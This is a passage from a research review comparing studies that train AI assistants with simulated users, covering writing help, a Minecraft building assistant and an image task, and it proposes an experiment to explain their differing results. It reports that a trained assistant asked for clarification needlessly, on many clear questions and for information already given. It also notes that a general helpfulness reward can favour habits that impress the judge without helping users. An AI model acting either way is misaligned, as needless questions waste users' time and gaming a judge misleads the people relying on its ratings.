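
Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the untrained Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained version. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People using the trained version finished 10.4% sooner than those using the untrained model and 15.6% sooner than those using the prompted model. They rated the quality of their documents 8.50 out of 10 on average.

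The training also made the assistant ask for clarification more often, sometimes unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. One participant in the writing study complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given.

### Building houses in Minecraft

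Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. The task is a true assistance game, in which the person can see a plan of the finished house and the assistant can't. The two don't exchange messages, so the assistant has to infer the plan, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible ones, from the person's actions. They share a reward of +1 for each correct action on a block and −1 for each wrong one.

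The assistant uses a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action. It then searches for the sequences of actions with the highest expected reward. Both the predictions and the search depend on the simulated person the assistant trains with, so the team compared eight simulated people, four of which are shown in the table. Prediction error is the cross entropy, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to people's actual actions.

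| Simulated builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward by planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | not applicable | 80% |

The simulated builders that only maximised reward were far too efficient to resemble people. The one that only imitated people predicted their individual actions best, but its small mistakes built up and it finished less of the house than people did. Combining imitation with planning matched people better overall. Chat simulators have a similar conflict between sounding human and keeping to a goal. In the building task, planning towards the goal largely resolved that conflict. The imitation data came from only five people and 18 building sessions.

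The team trained an assistant with each simulated builder, then tested each assistant with all eight builders. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising builders did worst, and those trained with builders that combined imitation and planning generally did best. An assistant can therefore learn poor habits from a simulated user that is too competent, as well as from one that is too agreeable.

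Only one of these assistants, AssistanceZero, which was trained with a simulated builder that combined imitation and planning, was later tested with real people. Sixteen participants each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. But the two AI assistants differed in their whole training method, so the study can't show how much of the benefit to people came from the choice of simulated builder.

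Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would often remove other misplaced blocks itself. This is closer to accepting correction than anything in the other three studies, although a misplaced block is easy to fix and nobody tried to shut the assistant down.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their approach to chat by prompting one language model to play the person and having another judge whether the task is complete. They say the first model might also be trained further on real conversations, and later results from Suh and colleagues suggest this could matter a lot.

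### Why the results differ

| Study | Simulated user in training | Reward | Task for people | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image clarification | Prompted, only answers questions | Share of hidden facts recovered | Match a visible photograph | Closer match with fewer answers |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompted, takes part in open conversation | Task score, length penalty and engagement rating | Write a document from a rough idea | More satisfaction in less time |
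| Suh and colleagues | Prompted or trained, takes part in open conversation | Helpfulness rating | Write a document from a rough idea | Clear preference only after practice with the trained simulator |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Imitates people and plans ahead | Correct actions minus wrong ones | Build from a visible plan | Fewer actions than building alone |

The image study and the one by Suh and colleagues don't strictly contradict each other, because the image study didn't include a trained simulator, which might have done even better. Still, there must be some reason a prompted simulator was good enough in the image study but not in the other.

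The reward may partly explain why the assistant trained with a prompted simulator failed to help real people. A general helpfulness rating leaves more room for habits that impress the judge without helping the user than a specific check, such as whether a description mentions a horse and buggy. People who compared the writing assistants often found the one trained with a prompted simulator thorough and polished but stiff. However, the assistant trained with a trained simulator was rated by the same judges and did help people, so the rating can't explain the failure on its own. It may do more harm when the simulated user is also too easy to please.

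The simulated user's role is probably more important. In the image study, it only had to look up facts in a description, which a prompted model can do well. In open conversation, it had to decide what to request next, whether a reply was good enough and when to leave, and prompted models often do these things differently from people. A comparison by Suh and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained one assistant with the trained simulator and another with a prompted simulator that used real openings. The gap between the two assistants grew as conversations got longer when the trained simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the prompted simulator did.

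CollabLLM is the main evidence against treating this as a general rule, because its simulated user was also prompted and held open conversations. However, its reward depended partly on a reference answer, and its training included document writing similar to what people later did with it.

The two writing studies also measured success differently. Participants in the CollabLLM study rated one assistant after working with it, while those in the study by Suh and colleagues chose between two replies at every turn. In that comparison, a clarifying question may look worse than a finished draft, even if the question would lead to a better document. An assistant that had learned to ask useful questions could therefore do worse in the second study. This is speculative, since neither study reports how people's choices depended on whether a reply asked a question.

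The simulation is also more realistic when the real user has a fixed target. Someone looking at a photograph has a definite answer to most questions, as does a simulated user with a written description, whereas someone writing a personal statement may decide what they want only after reading a draft. But a fixed target doesn't seem to be necessary, since people in the CollabLLM study also started with a rough idea and still benefited.

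Differences between the models are harder to rule out. The image assistant and CollabLLM both had 8 billion parameters, while the assistant in the study by Suh and colleagues had 3 billion. Suh and colleagues found that larger prompted simulators didn't help, but they didn't try a larger assistant. A more capable assistant might learn more from the same imperfect simulator.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

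Researchers could start with the image task and train four copies of one assistant. Two would practise with a prompted simulator and two with a trained one. In each pair, one assistant's reward would be the share of facts recovered, and the other's would be a judge's rating. People would then compare each assistant's final images with those from the untrained version.

If the reward explains the disagreement, the prompted simulator should produce a helpful assistant with the first reward but not with the second. If the simulated user's role matters more, it should produce one with both rewards, because the simulator would still only answer questions about a description. Researchers could test the effect of a fixed target by showing half of the participants a photograph and letting the other half request a picture of their own. They could test the effect of the model by repeating the experiment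 with a larger assistant.

Trained simulators often lose track of goals with many parts, and these descriptions contain at least 20 facts. Researchers would therefore also have to check the trained simulator's answers against the descriptions before using it to train an assistant.

The human part would be expensive. With at least 90 people per comparison, Suh and colleagues estimated each win rate to within about four percentage points. Testing whether the reward changes one simulator's advantage over the other requires combining four such win rates, which gives a margin of about eight points, as large as the differences they found. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many people, or about 1,440 across the four assistants.

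To provide evidence about deference, the studies would also need to let the assistants go ahead without asking. In the image study, the assistant asked a question at every turn until the person stopped it, so the results with people show that it learned to ask better questions but don't show that it learned when to ask.
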